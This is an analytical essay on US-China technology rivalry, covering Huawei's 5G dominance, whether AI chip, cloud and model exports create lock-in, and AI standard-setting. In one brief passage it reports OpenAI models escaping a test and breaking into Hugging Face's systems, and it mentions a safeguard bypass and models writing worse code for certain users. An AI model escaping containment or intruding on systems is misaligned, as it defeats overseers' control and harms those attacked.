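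The United States also tried to cut off Huawei's supplies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for American exports to the company, and in 2020 it blocked the company from getting advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Huawei's share of global smartphone shipments fell from 20 percent in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered to only 4 percent by December 2024. Its network business suffered much less, partly because network equipment depends less on the newest chips. Balbontin supports keeping Huawei out of networks but thinks the supply controls backfired. He estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

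Other governments responded differently from one another. In September 2025, six American allies, including Britain and Germany, were phasing out Huawei's 5G equipment, while nine others, including Italy, Spain and South Korea, still used it. Another 12 countries had banned it, and 10 had excluded it without a ban. But 3.2 billion people outside China lived in countries whose 5G networks relied on Huawei's equipment.

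The European Union is still debating how to handle high-risk suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a reform of EU cybersecurity law, which Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, describe as the natural next step after the EU's 2020 guidance on 5G security. The Commission wanted operators to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment within 36 months. Member states wanted a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, and telecom executives opposed the plan, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026).

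Cost is one reason. The GSMA, the operators' trade association, estimated that replacement would cost up to €40 billion, about four times the Commission's figure (Udinmwen, 2026, *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more*). That may be too high, since operators gain from a high estimate and €40 billion is more than the world spent on radio equipment in 2025. But even the Commission's figure would be a large bill for an industry that had already paid for working equipment.

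By early December, member states had reportedly dropped a provision that would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026). Huawei could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

### Huawei's market share now

Huawei remains the world's largest supplier of telecom equipment. Its share rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024 despite the bans, though it might have grown much more without them.

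Published market shares differ because some cover all telecom equipment, including fiber-optic systems and internet routers, and others cover only radio equipment. The table's figures for all equipment come from Kizhakedath's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*, and its rankings for radio equipment come from TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026).

| Market | Worldwide | Outside China |
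|---|---|---|
| All telecom equipment, first half of 2025 | Huawei 31%, Nokia 13%, Ericsson 12% | Huawei 21%, Nokia 17%, Ericsson 16% |
| Radio equipment, 2025 | Huawei first, Ericsson second | Ericsson first, Huawei second |

TelecomLead's *Global Telecom Equipment Market Rebounds in 2025 with 4% Growth* gives Huawei a higher share, 41 percent, but that figure excludes North America. In 2025, Huawei ranked first in radio equipment in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and Latin America, third in Europe, and outside the top three in North America. The worldwide and non-Chinese leaders were still the same in early 2026 (Tomás, *Emerging markets drove global RAN growth in Q1, Omdia says*, 2026). Across all telecom equipment, Huawei gained share outside China in the first half of 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment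 Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026).

### What did winning bring?

If winning means selling the most equipment, China won. Huawei leads in radio equipment and in core networks (IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia’s 2025 Mobile Core Network Leaders*), and no US supplier offers a comparable range of equipment.

Lewis argued in *Can Telephones Race?* that this was the wrong measure and that the United States was "not losing". He expected most of the money to come from what people did with 5G, as it had with 4G. American developers initially had 91 percent of the world's mobile app downloads, and American companies made the operating systems on nine out of ten smartphones, even though the United States did not dominate network equipment sales.

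Some of his other predictions failed. He thought Huawei would struggle to make 5G equipment without American technology, but it replaced more than 13,000 components and kept selling. He also expected operators to move to open systems that combine parts from several suppliers, which would make Huawei's hardware less important. But five companies held 96 percent of the radio equipment market in the first half of 2026 (Fierce Network, *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group*, 2026). One market analyst expects networks that mix suppliers to make up less than 10 percent of the market in 2029.

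Lewis was closer to the truth about money. Annual sales of radio equipment fell from $45 billion in 2022 to $35 billion in 2024 and were flat in 2025. Ericsson, the leader outside China, cut more than 15,600 jobs between the start of 2023 and September 2025. In 2026, the largest cloud companies are spending about 20 times as much on AI infrastructure as the whole radio equipment market is worth.

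The new business that Lewis hoped 5G would create has also been slow to appear. He expected industrial uses, such as smart factories, to matter more than consumer apps. Many of these would benefit from network slicing, in which an operator reserves part of its network for a customer and guarantees its performance. Slicing needs standalone 5G, which most operators still lack, and Ericsson counted only 106 slicing offerings worldwide in November 2026. So it is hard to say that any country has won the wealth 5G was supposed to bring. American technology companies have prospered, but nobody can easily separate the revenue they owe to 5G from what they would have earned over 4G.

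Revenue does not measure security, and Lewis accepted that it matters who makes the equipment. A company that supplies and updates a country's network may be able to help its own government spy on that country or disrupt its communications. The United States largely removed that risk at home but could not persuade many other countries to do the same. The Spanish operator Telefónica told an American official in 2020 that it would soon have "clean networks" in Brazil and Germany, but it remains a big Huawei customer in both.

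## Do AI exports bind countries as Huawei's 5G equipment did?

Michael Kratsios has applied to AI what he learned from trying to talk other countries out of using Huawei equipment. In a CSIS interview, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he recalled that ministers turned down Western equipment that Americans considered better, because the United States could not put together an attractive package.

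He thinks losing the same contest over AI would be more serious, because governments will use models to handle tax returns, health records and even campsite permits, and the models will take in the data. A country that ran these services on an adversary's model would be trusting the adversary with far more than its phone network. David Sacks warned that China was already exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to developing countries. Unless American AI was equally easy to buy, he wrote in a post quoted in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world".

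Trump responded in July 2025 by ordering what became the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies would offer foreign buyers a complete package, from chips to applications, with diplomatic and financial support from the US government. Kratsios said that technology managers at large American companies are used to comparing cloud providers and models and playing sellers off against each other, but a foreign minister may want something that simply works. Kratsios also wanted the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, two federal agencies accustomed to financing aircraft and ports, to finance AI. Stephen Lang, a retired ambassador, warned at CSIS that money from these agencies had made no significant difference in earlier contests over telecom networks.

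*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), describes the program as an attempt to fill foreign data centers with American technology while China is still short of chips.

Kratsios himself pointed out that, unlike with 5G, "we actually have a U.S. alternative." No American company sold a full range of 5G equipment, but American companies lead in chips, cloud services and the most capable models. This makes American AI easier to sell, but does not mean buyers will be stuck with it. Huawei's customers were stuck because its radios came with its software, stayed in use for years and were expensive to replace. Huawei also kept some access to the equipment through updates and could make enough to supply much of the world.

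### Chinese models on American chips

AI Frontiers argues that AI chips, unlike Huawei's radios, are general-purpose hardware, and the seller has no say in which models the customer runs.

Suppose a government ministry buys 1,000 chips designed by the American company Nvidia for $40 million and puts them in its own data center. Its engineers download Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, train it further on old questions from taxpayers, and use it to answer new ones. Nvidia has earned a one-time share of the $40 million, and American model developers have earned nothing. Alibaba may have earned nothing either, since the download was free, but it has gained a user who might later pay for its other services.

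The US government could block the ministry from buying more chips, and the Chinese government could stop Alibaba from releasing new models, but neither could stop the ministry from using the copy of Qwen it already has. The ministry buys all its chips from American companies but uses no American models. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has written that "Winning the AI race = market share", but who is winning in a case like this depends on whether he means the market for chips or for models.

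AI Frontiers reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models in 2024 on American hardware. This is strong evidence that selling American chips does not lead buyers to adopt American models. It also gives some support to the view that AI exports bind countries, because these developers had more reason than anyone to use Chinese chips, and nearly all of them still chose American ones.

Dean Ball, the main staff author of Trump's order on AI exports, has acknowledged that the United States could subsidize data centers abroad and then find them "being used to run models from China or elsewhere". He proposes that American model developers help build and operate the data centers, as OpenAI offers to do in its "OpenAI for Countries" program. But according to AI Frontiers, most of the deals announced by December 2025 were plain sales of hardware, often with no published conditions.

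It also suggests that chip exports may favor Chinese models, since buyers who own their chips often want an open-weight model they can run privately, and most of the best ones are Chinese. This is plausible for governments with their own data centers, but it matters less for people who use ChatGPT or rent a model from an American cloud company.

### What it costs to leave

A buyer has a reason to switch suppliers when the savings over the remaining years of use would exceed the cost of switching. Switching 5G radios costs so much that a rival's lower price seldom justifies it.

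Switching models is much cheaper. Suppose the ministry pays $2 million a year to use an American model over the internet, and a rival charges 40 percent less. If rewriting the instructions and repeating the tests costs $200,000, the ministry recovers that cost in three months. Goujon and colleagues conclude that lock-in is hard to achieve with models, and note that many companies already run several at once.

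Chips are in between. If a competitor offered the same computing power for $32 million, the ministry would still keep the chips it had already paid for. But chips improve so quickly that the ministry will probably want new ones, and have a chance to change suppliers, sooner than a mobile operator would replace its radios. Huawei, for example, plans a new generation each year from 2026 to 2028 and promises to double the computing power each time, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

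Nvidia's main defense at that point is CUDA, the software platform that programmers use to divide a calculation among the many small processors on its chips. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades building libraries of ready-made code for CUDA, and programs written for it usually need changes before they can run on other chips. Suppose rewriting and testing its programs would cost the ministry $5 million. It would still switch when its chips wore out, because it would save $8 million on the new ones. A university with a tenth as many chips would save only $800,000, so it would stay with Nvidia if its programs were just as complicated. CUDA should therefore bind small buyers more tightly than large ones.

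Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* argues that buyers can overcome this kind of lock-in. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic has moved most of its computing from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's and Google's. However, these companies employ some of the world's best engineers, and they only moved from one American chip to another. A foreign ministry has far fewer engineers, but it may also need less custom code if it only runs a popular model that others have already adapted to several kinds of chips.

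China is a better test of whether buyers can do without American hardware. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data center, but The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese laboratories still trained theirs mostly on Nvidia chips. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). China's experience is weak evidence of what a buyer with a free choice would do, because the American and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales there. But it does show that CUDA hinders training models much more than running them, and most importing countries want to run them.

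Cloud services may bind customers more tightly than chips do. A government that rents computing power often stores its records in the provider's databases and builds its applications with the provider's tools. To leave the provider, it has to move the records and rebuild the applications while keeping services such as tax collection running. Lang believes China is repeating its 5G strategy with cloud services, as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei invest heavily in them in Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

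The data Kratsios worries about does not create lock-in by itself. If the ministry keeps its own copy of the taxpayers' questions, it can use them to train another model. His point is stronger as an argument about who might see the data.

### Control after the sale

Just Security compares AI chips to generators. The manufacturer of a generator does not decide what the owner powers with it, but an electric utility can raise prices or cut off customers. A closed model that customers use over the internet is more like the utility.

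In 2026, Anthropic suspended all users' access to its Fable 5 model days after releasing it. Someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, which led to an export control order that caused the suspension. Goujon and colleagues report that the shutdown renewed fears about depending on American models.

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had a related problem when OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into its systems. It asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then contained the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which it ran on its own computers.

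| What the buyer uses | Can the supplier interfere later? | What leaving requires |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 5G radios | Possibly, through software updates | New equipment at thousands of sites |
| Chips the buyer owns | Very little, but its government can block further sales | New chips and perhaps rewritten code |
| A cloud service | Yes | Moving data and rebuilding applications |
| A closed model over the internet | Yes, immediately | New instructions and tests |
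| A downloaded open-weight model | Hardly at all | Another download, new tests and perhaps more training |

With 5G, the equipment that was hardest to replace also gave the supplier access to the network. AI exports often have only one of these two features. A supplier can cut off access to a closed model in minutes, but customers can also switch to another fairly quickly. Chips take longer to replace, but they give the seller little control. Cloud services come closest to Huawei's position, because the provider keeps control and leaving is expensive.

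AI Frontiers therefore recommends that the United States rent out chips rather than sell them. American cloud companies would earn money every year, check who their customers were and stop prohibited uses. But other governments can also see that renting would give the United States more leverage. That makes it less attractive to any buyer with an alternative, and Chinese open-weight models are now a good one.

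A model on a computer with no outside connection cannot send data to its developer, but the developer may have trained it to behave in ways the buyer would not want. *America Lost the 5G Race* (Krejsa, Costello and Benich, 2026) mentions findings that Chinese models write worse code for users who appear to belong to politically marginalized groups. Buyers can test for such problems, but they may not think of the right test.

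### Can China supply the chips?

Sacks's claim about Chinese models had some merit, but there is little evidence that Huawei was exporting AI chips when he wrote his post. In 2025 Huawei had offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors. By late August 2026 nobody had confirmed a completed sale, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026).

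One reason is that Huawei cannot make enough chips. Estimates of its output in 2025 vary widely. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire reports a US government figure of 200,000 chips for all of China and estimates of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. AI Frontiers gives 805,000. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million.

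Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best chip of 2026 has about one-seventh the computing power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. With a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as powerful, Huawei will produce roughly 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to still be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

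But output could grow quickly. Goujon and colleagues calculate that China could make enough processors for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Huawei chips in 2027, depending on how many come out without defects and how much factory capacity goes to AI. The actual number may be lower because each chip also needs a special kind of fast memory. Three South Korean and American companies control the market for this memory, and the United States has banned its sale to China.

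For now, Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make, and the company recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent. Electricity use gives foreign buyers another reason to hesitate. One of Huawei's large systems uses about 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system to do the same computing.

American pressure has also kept Huawei out. Goujon and colleagues report that its attempts to sell small quantities of AI chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia failed under the threat of a US backlash. The United States has made some trade deals conditional on respect for its export controls, and it considers using Huawei's AI chips a violation of those controls. In the 5G contest, the United States had nothing comparable to offer or withhold. This pressure will probably work less well if Huawei becomes able to supply chips in large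 numbers.

The clearest test so far has been in Egypt. In the summer of 2026, Huawei bid on a government tender there, offering 1,408 of its newest chips for training models and another 600 for running them, with construction to take 12 months. The data centers would serve military and surveillance purposes as well as other parts of the government, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026). The chips would have had only about as much computing power as a few hundred of Nvidia's best, and DeepSeek's planned data center would use 80 times as many. But even such a small sale would have shown that Huawei could export AI chips at all.

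The State Department tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping visited Cairo. On September 8, a week after Xi arrived, three companies signed agreements to build Egypt's first "sovereign" AI data center with Nvidia technology (Williams, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, 2026). The Egyptian government announced a $1 billion project the next day (Nieuws.nl, *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, puts the project's capacity at 200 megawatts, while Williams writes that it will start with 20.

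Lee considers this a victory for Washington. The deal supports Kratsios's point about having an alternative, since Egypt had an American option within weeks of Huawei's offer. But Huawei may not have lost. It bid for government computing, while Vodafone will look for business customers for the new data center, so Egypt may have room for both. The deal also does little to guarantee the use of American models. Cassava, which will operate the data center, plans to rent out processing power, and unless the contracts forbid it, customers could use that power to run Qwen.

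### "Good enough, cheap enough"

Krejsa, Costello and Benich, two of whom held technology security posts in the Biden and Trump administrations, fear that the United States will lose the AI contest the way it lost 5G. In their account, American officials trusted in the quality of Western equipment while Huawei and ZTE won over poorer countries with equipment that was "good enough, cheap enough". The warnings and bans came after many operators had installed it. They argue that Chinese models are now close behind American ones and free to download.

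They acknowledge that AI differs from 5G in that its inputs are more varied, consumers have more influence on the market, and the competition is easier to see. They recommend investing in affordable American open-weight models, helping foreign ones such as those of France's Mistral, and no longer asking countries to choose between an American and a Chinese bloc.

Download figures are good evidence that Chinese models are spreading. Chinese models accounted for more than 2 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, or 41 percent of the total, compared with 31 percent for American models. But one company may download a model many times, while someone who uses ChatGPT every day downloads nothing. The figures therefore show that China leads in open-weight models, but not that it leads in AI use overall.

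Companies, like poorer countries, are choosing models on price. Goujon and colleagues report that companies, including American ones, increasingly keep expensive American models for complex work and send routine tasks to cheaper Chinese ones, which can cut the cost of running models by up to 90 percent. They consider the spread of Chinese models a security risk and expect it to put pressure on the US government to respond, perhaps with sanctions or other measures short of a full ban.

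The American companies could have used any American model, so their choices strongly support the claim that "good enough, cheap enough" wins customers. But low prices may not keep those customers. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, nearly halved its spending on AI, in part by sending its engineers' requests to cheaper Chinese models by default. A company that can switch models this easily can switch back to an American one when the price is low enough.

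Other users could find it harder to leave. A company that has trained a Chinese model on its own data and built products around it would have more work to do than Coinbase, and a large company may not know everywhere its programmers have used one. But switching models would not require sending engineers to thousands of sites. So far, Chinese models have won customers with low prices, as Huawei's 5G equipment did, but there is much less evidence that those customers cannot leave.

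### Which layers are most like 5G?

Goujon and colleagues scored the United States, its allies and China from 0 to 4 on each of eight layers of technology, based on market share. They define the stack more broadly than usual, including raw materials and the devices that will use AI. The allies are the rest of the G7, the European Union, and countries such as South Korea and Taiwan.

| Layer | United States | Allies | China |
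|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Telecom networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The scores measure who sells the most, not who can keep customers. China and the United States are nearly level in models, but models are easy to replace. The semiconductor score covers manufacturing, materials and equipment but not chip design, so it understates the strength of companies like Nvidia. The American lead in cloud infrastructure is probably more durable than either country's position in models.

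China's advantage in connected devices, such as drones and industrial robots, could also last. Suppose a factory buys Chinese robots, links them through a private 5G network built by Huawei and uses a Chinese model to coordinate them. It could change the model fairly easily, but to replace the robots and the network, it would have to buy new equipment and stop production during installation. This would be much more like the original 5G problem. Chinese suppliers have a head start, since Huawei and ZTE have made about half of all 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018.

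Goujon and colleagues expect the Chinese government to try to turn the popularity of free models into sales of Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centers full of Chinese chips. It has not yet done so on a large scale. Lee reports that Chinese technology companies have made dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, but the largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture. By comparison, McGuire estimates that the 35,000 Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell to the Emirates in 2025 had half as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. Many of the Chinese agreements are for surveillance and "smart city" systems. These contracts are small, but a city that has connected thousands of cameras to one supplier's software would find it much harder to switch than a company that has downloaded Qwen.

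## Can a country gain power over AI by setting its technical standards?

A supplier can make customers dependent on its products. Some American commentators worry about a broader dependence, in which a rival country writes the technical standards that everybody's products must follow. In *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*, Tews and Hogg (2025) warn that China wants to dominate these standards, and that the United States has left room for it by withdrawing from standards work over the past decade. This worry makes most sense for technologies that need a shared standard to work, and most AI does not need one.

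### Why a phone needs a standard and a model does not

A phone designed in South Korea has to work on a Brazilian network built with Swedish equipment. The phone can connect only if it and the antenna were designed to use the same frequencies, timing, data encoding and method of verifying whose phone it is. The mobile industry therefore needed a common specification for 5G, and companies with patents on technology in it can charge every phone maker.

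The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US-China Decoupling in AI* (2025) disputes the belief that the leader in AI will set global standards, as Microsoft and Intel did for personal computers with "Wintel". It argues that language models do not need to be compatible with one another, because they take in text and return text. Someone in Lagos can use an American model and a Chinese one on the same day. Models are applications that run on top of networks and operating systems, where the need for compatibility is much greater, so there may be "no AI equivalent of Wintel".

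That is true of a model that only answers questions. Many models now also work as agents that search databases, edit files or book travel, and an agent has to connect to other companies' software. Agents therefore need some compatibility, though much less than a phone network does.

### Four kinds of AI standard

World Trade Organization rules define technical standards as voluntary (Rühlig 2023, *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*). A standard can still become hard to avoid if a government writes it into law, or if a product is so widely used that others have to make their products compatible with it. AI standards differ a lot in how likely either is.

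| Kind of standard | Example | Royalties | Lock-in | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and management | ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Low | None, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Testing and safety | ISO/IEC 42119-8 (proposed) | Unlikely | Low | Only if a government requires the test |
| Legal compliance | EN 18286 | None | Low | Strong in the EU, though companies can comply in other ways |
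| Interoperability | Model Context Protocol | None | Low now, but could grow | None |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organization should manage its use of AI, for example by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. Certified companies may use different models, so the standard does not tie them to a supplier.

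SC 42 is the AI committee that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, set up in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, according to ISO, but China takes part too. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore drew more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including the United States and China.

At that meeting Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A country with no leading AI company can gain some influence this way, because whoever drafts a test helps decide what counts as safe.

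European standards have the most legal force. The European Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical details for the EU's AI Act. Their joint committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Once the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that any high-risk AI system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can ignore the standard, but must then prove in another way that it complies with the law.

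CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, in July. The standard took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

The other standards are late. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to let some drafts skip the final vote if an earlier consultation went well, a step that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. Lawmakers still cited the delay when they amended the AI Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the act will not take full effect until 2028. There is also a dispute about who writes the standards. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed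 the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The EU gains power from these standards because it controls access to a large market, and foreign companies must take account of the standards to sell there. A Chinese or American engineer who got a clause into EN 18286 could help their employer, but would not give their government a way to cut off European users.

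Among AI standards, interoperability standards are the most like those in telecom. The best-known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the American company Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that uses MCP gets a list of functions from an outside tool, such as a calendar, and the inputs each function requires. The model picks a function, the program sends the request, and the result goes back to the model as text. A shared protocol reduces the software needed to connect 10 AI applications to 50 tools from as many as 500 pieces to 60, because each application and each tool needs only one piece.

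Because MCP saves so much work, it spread quickly without any government's help. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu adopted it in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source software. Google had already given the Linux Foundation its own protocol, Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. Anyone can use either protocol without paying royalties.

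A common format can also make it easier to leave the company that invented it. DeepSeek designed its online service to accept requests in the format invented by OpenAI, an American company. A programmer can therefore switch from OpenAI to DeepSeek by changing a few lines of code.

### What China is trying to do

Two technical committees of China's national standards agency, TC28 for information technology and TC260 for cybersecurity, produce most of the country's AI standards. Junhua Zhu, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, found that companies and research institutes had drafted all the national AI standards then in force. He describes the system as led by enterprises and guided by the state. It looks more centrally controlled than that because an institute under the industry ministry runs both committees' secretariats.

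The guidance matters most where politics is involved. TC260's security standard for generative AI lists five main risks in training data and output, and the first is violating "core socialist values".

In *Strategic technology competition revisited*, Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin (2025) studied China's goals for AI standards. They searched a Chinese legal database for policies on AI standardization issued up to October 2024 and found five. They then followed the references in those five to other policies until they had 38 documents, and recorded the goals and methods in each. The most common goal, in 19 documents, was to spread Chinese standards abroad, while 18 aimed to give companies and markets a larger role. The most common method, in 11, was to use the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects in other countries.

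Zhu and colleagues conclude that China has moved from state-led standards toward ones that companies develop, and toward open-source software that becomes a standard because many people use it. They also see China turning to developing countries as Western governments restrict Chinese products and standards bodies treat Chinese proposals with more suspicion.

There is good evidence that companies play a growing role in setting standards. A 2017 revision of China's standardization law encouraged them to take part, and Zhu and colleagues show how Baidu has done so. In 2017 the government chose Baidu to build a shared platform for self-driving vehicles and gave it space for testing. Baidu has since shared resources with more than 240 universities, so many Chinese engineers learn on its software. It also led the drafting of the country's first two standards for automated buses.

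The other two conclusions have weaker support in the documents. Open source was not one of the ten categories that Zhu and colleagues counted, so their conclusion about it depends more on recent events, such as DeepSeek's success and China's July 2025 global AI governance plan. Half of the 38 documents date from 2019 or later, but only two of the 11 that mention the Belt and Road Initiative do. The count shows that China has long wanted to spread its standards in developing countries, but not that it wants this more than before. Zhu and colleagues had no data on how many foreign companies use Chinese standards, and they report that China's many bilateral standards agreements have had little practical effect.

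Western restrictions limit China's ambitions, and Zhu and colleagues think weak basic research does too. A company that invents a method others build on can often set the standards for how their products work together, while a company that applies someone else's method usually sets standards only for its own application. China's AI standards mostly cover uses such as face recognition and self-driving cars, and American models had about three times as many citations as Chinese ones. However, the citation figures come from a 2024 report, and Chinese models have since overtaken American ones in downloads, so this limit may be weakening.

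Some people in China want to rely less on standards committees. Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics research center in Shenzhen, proposes a "code-as-standard" strategy in *China's AI Gambit* (2025). China would export products with its open-source standards built in, so that anyone who adopted the product would also adopt the standard. He also wants international standards to include Chinese interface protocols, model formats and evaluation methods.

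Liu cites as a precedent TCP/IP, the set of rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet. In 1982 the US Defense Department made it the standard for military communications, and from January 1, 1983, every computer on the department's network had to use it or lose its connection. The government also paid for versions that worked on different kinds of computers, and programmers could get the code as part of a widely used operating system.

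But the Pentagon could set a deadline because it controlled the network, and no Chinese agency has that power over foreign AI developers. TCP/IP also gave the United States less control than Liu suggests. China uses it to run a heavily censored internet, and Huawei sells equipment based on it worldwide. American companies made a lot of money from the internet, but mainly because they built popular products on a standard that anyone could use.

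### When both countries need the same standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TCP/IP, is a good place to see whether rivalry has split a standards body. *U.S.-China economic interdependence has not declined — it has standardized!* (Ding, 2025) examines who wrote 3,555 IETF documents published between 2010 and 2024. Ding recorded each author's organization and where it was headquartered, then mapped who had written with whom.

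Ding found that Chinese organizations were more central to the co-authorship network in 2017–2024 than in 2010–2016. This is evidence against the internet splitting into Chinese and American camps, which should have led authors to work increasingly with people from their own country. Over the whole period, two authors from the same organization had about four times the odds of writing together as two from different organizations. Once Ding accounted for this, whether the authors' organizations had headquarters in the same country made almost no difference.

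Ding also looked at cases in which China had promoted its own standard. In 2003 it announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to use WAPI, a Chinese alternative to the security system in Wi-Fi. It later dropped the requirement, partly because Chinese companies had become committed to Wi-Fi. Similarly, China had promoted a domestic specification for security chips but voted for the international one in 2015. The number of Chinese companies on the international list of approved suppliers rose from two in 2013 to seven in 2024.

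These results come from what Ding calls an early rough draft, and writing a document together is an indirect measure of economic dependence. In the discussion of his talk, recorded in the IETF's *RASPRG minutes* (2025), a participant suggested that he also measure how widely companies use the standards. But *The effect of Chinese government policy on transnational internet standard-setting*, a separate study based on five decades of data, supports part of his conclusion. It found that a change in Chinese policy around 2002 greatly increased Chinese participation in the IETF, and that the newcomers joined its network in much the same way as Europeans and Americans.

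In 2019 Chinese engineers proposed New IP, a set of internet protocols that could have made users easier to trace. The American critics Tews and Hogg treat the proposal as a warning of what China wants. Ding emphasizes that Huawei later began presenting New IP as an addition to existing standards and accepted the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as the natural place to discuss it. Both interpretations could be right, since a government may want control and still find the drawbacks of leaving a worldwide standard too great.

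Ding's argument applies only where a worldwide standard saves a lot of money. Chatbots mostly do not need one, so China and the United States could have different standards for them at little cost. A split in AI standards is therefore more likely than a split in the internet, and would be less harmful.

### Could AI get a compulsory gateway?

The strongest counterargument is that AI may become more like telecom as it becomes part of other systems. Suppose banks accept payment instructions from AI agents only if the agents have a digital certificate, and a foundation dominated by American companies issues the certificates. Anyone could still copy the protocol, but the US government could press the foundation to refuse certificates to Chinese agents. In a similar case, several industry bodies, including the Wi-Fi Alliance, temporarily restricted Huawei's participation after the US government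 put the company on a trade blacklist in May 2019.

That would be real power, but hard to keep. China could issue its own certificates, and banks that wanted Chinese customers would have a reason to accept both kinds. Software can also translate between two agent protocols, so neither side would have to give up its own. The danger would be greatest if one foundation's certificates became universal before anyone built an alternative.

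Safety tests could become a condition of market entry sooner, because a government only has to require them. China has already made its content rules part of a national security standard. Zhu and colleagues note that this could keep Chinese and American chatbots out of each other's markets, but they doubt that China has the will or the ability to make other countries adopt the standard. As with European standards, a required test gives power to the government that controls the market, even if someone else wrote the test.

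The argument that AI could have a standard everyone must use, as telecom does, is strongest for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Phones regularly send the network a report on how well its signals are arriving. Engineers at 3GPP, the body that wrote the 5G specifications, have studied using one small AI model in the phone to compress this report and another at the antenna to reconstruct it. The two models have to be compatible even if rival companies made them. If 6G required this technique, every phone maker would need it, and companies with patents on it could collect royalties. But these models only process radio signals, so a country could dominate them without gaining control over which chatbots people use.

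Factories are a bigger concern. Goujon and colleagues argue that China is combining AI, robots and wireless networks into one industrial package. It has reserved radio frequencies for factories and ports, and in September 2025 it published a directory of more than 560 industrial uses of 5G to show other countries. Goujon and colleagues expect China to use its success at home to win support for international standards that favor its companies.

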